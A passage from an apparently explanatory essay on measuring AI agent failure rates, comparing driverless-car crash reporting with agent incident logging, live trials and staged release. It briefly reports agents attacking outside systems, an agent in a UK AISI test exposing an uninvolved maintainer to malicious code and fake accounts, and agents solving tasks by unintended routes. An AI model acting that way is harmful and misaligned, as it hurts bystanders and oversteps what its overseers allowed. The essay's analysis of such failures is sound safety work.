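Compulsory reporting solves part of this problem. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes on US public roads in which an automated driving system was in use at the time or up to 30 seconds earlier. Under the rules as amended in 2025, companies must report serious crashes within five days and less serious ones monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The reports follow a standard form and include crashes that would never make the news, which brings the share reported in the formula much closer to 100%.

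But the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drove, and NHTSA warns that its counts are not adjusted for mileage. A company that reports 100 crashes may be safer than one that reports 20 if it drove ten times as far. Waymo publishes its mileage, which allowed researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Crash reports also leave out failures that don't lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving into a closed lane.

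A similar rule for other agents would need to define clearly what to report. Most people can recognise a car crash, but a wrong refund or a misleading summary may look like ordinary work. The rule would also need a measure of use. Suppose two agents each delete the wrong file ten times in a million tasks, but one takes a single action per task and the other takes 100. Their failure rates per task are the same, but the second agent's rate per action is a hundredth of the first's. The rate per task is probably more useful to customers and the rate per action to engineers, so developers could reasonably publish both.

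Even when a log is complete, the denominator of a failure rate has to include only situations in which the failure could have happened. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by all 481 million records would give a misleading rate of about one in 120 million, because many of those records presumably came from work in which the agent had no opportunity to attack an outside system.

### The costs of live trials, and staged release

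Live trials can include surprises that nobody thought to simulate, but they are usually small. Agents of Chaos covered at most 84 agent-days, with six agents running for up to two weeks. Even if it had produced no serious failures, the rule of three would not have excluded a failure rate of 3.6% of agent-days, even assuming the days were independent.

A trial is hard to repeat because it changes the people and systems in it. Participants learn, agents keep their notes, and developers replace the models. Even within its two weeks, Agents of Chaos didn't test one fixed system, because the software was upgraded halfway through.

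The ethical problem is harder to avoid, because realism often comes from contact with people outside the trial. The maintainer in UK AISI's incident had to deal with malicious code and fake accounts without having volunteered. AISI has since promised to restrict internet access unless testers can justify it, to monitor tests as they run and to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These changes are sensible, but tighter isolation may also remove some of the surprises that make live trials useful. Project Vend carried less risk, because its customers knew they were dealing with an experiment and a bad decision usually cost the shop a few dollars.

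Staged release is a partial answer. A company first gives its agent to a small number of people who know that it is new, watches what happens, and expands only if the results are acceptable. Suppose the agent has a harmful fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks, and each user gives it ten tasks a day:

| Release | Tasks | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users for a week | 7,000 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 users for a week | 70,000 | 7 |
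| A million users for one day | 10 million | 1,000 |

The first group has about an even chance of encountering the fault, and the second will almost certainly encounter it. If someone notices and the company halts the release at that point, the fault will probably have affected fewer than ten people, instead of 1,000 on the first day of a full release.

During a staged release, the company can also count every task, which gives it the missing denominator for a failure rate. If it chooses the early users at random and leaves similar users on the old version, it can compare the two versions' failure rates. The comparison is less reliable if the early users are volunteers, who may be more skilled or more forgiving than later users.

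A company can also expand an agent's permissions in stages. An email agent might start by reading messages and suggesting actions, then move messages to a folder users can recover them from, and only later delete anything permanently. This would limit the damage from a failure like Yue's, if software enforces the restrictions at each stage.

Some failures will still appear only after the last stage. A week is too short to reveal a problem that takes months to build up, and every major update can introduce faults that the earlier stages never tested for. Other problems, like the queue for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout, appear only once a fleet is large.
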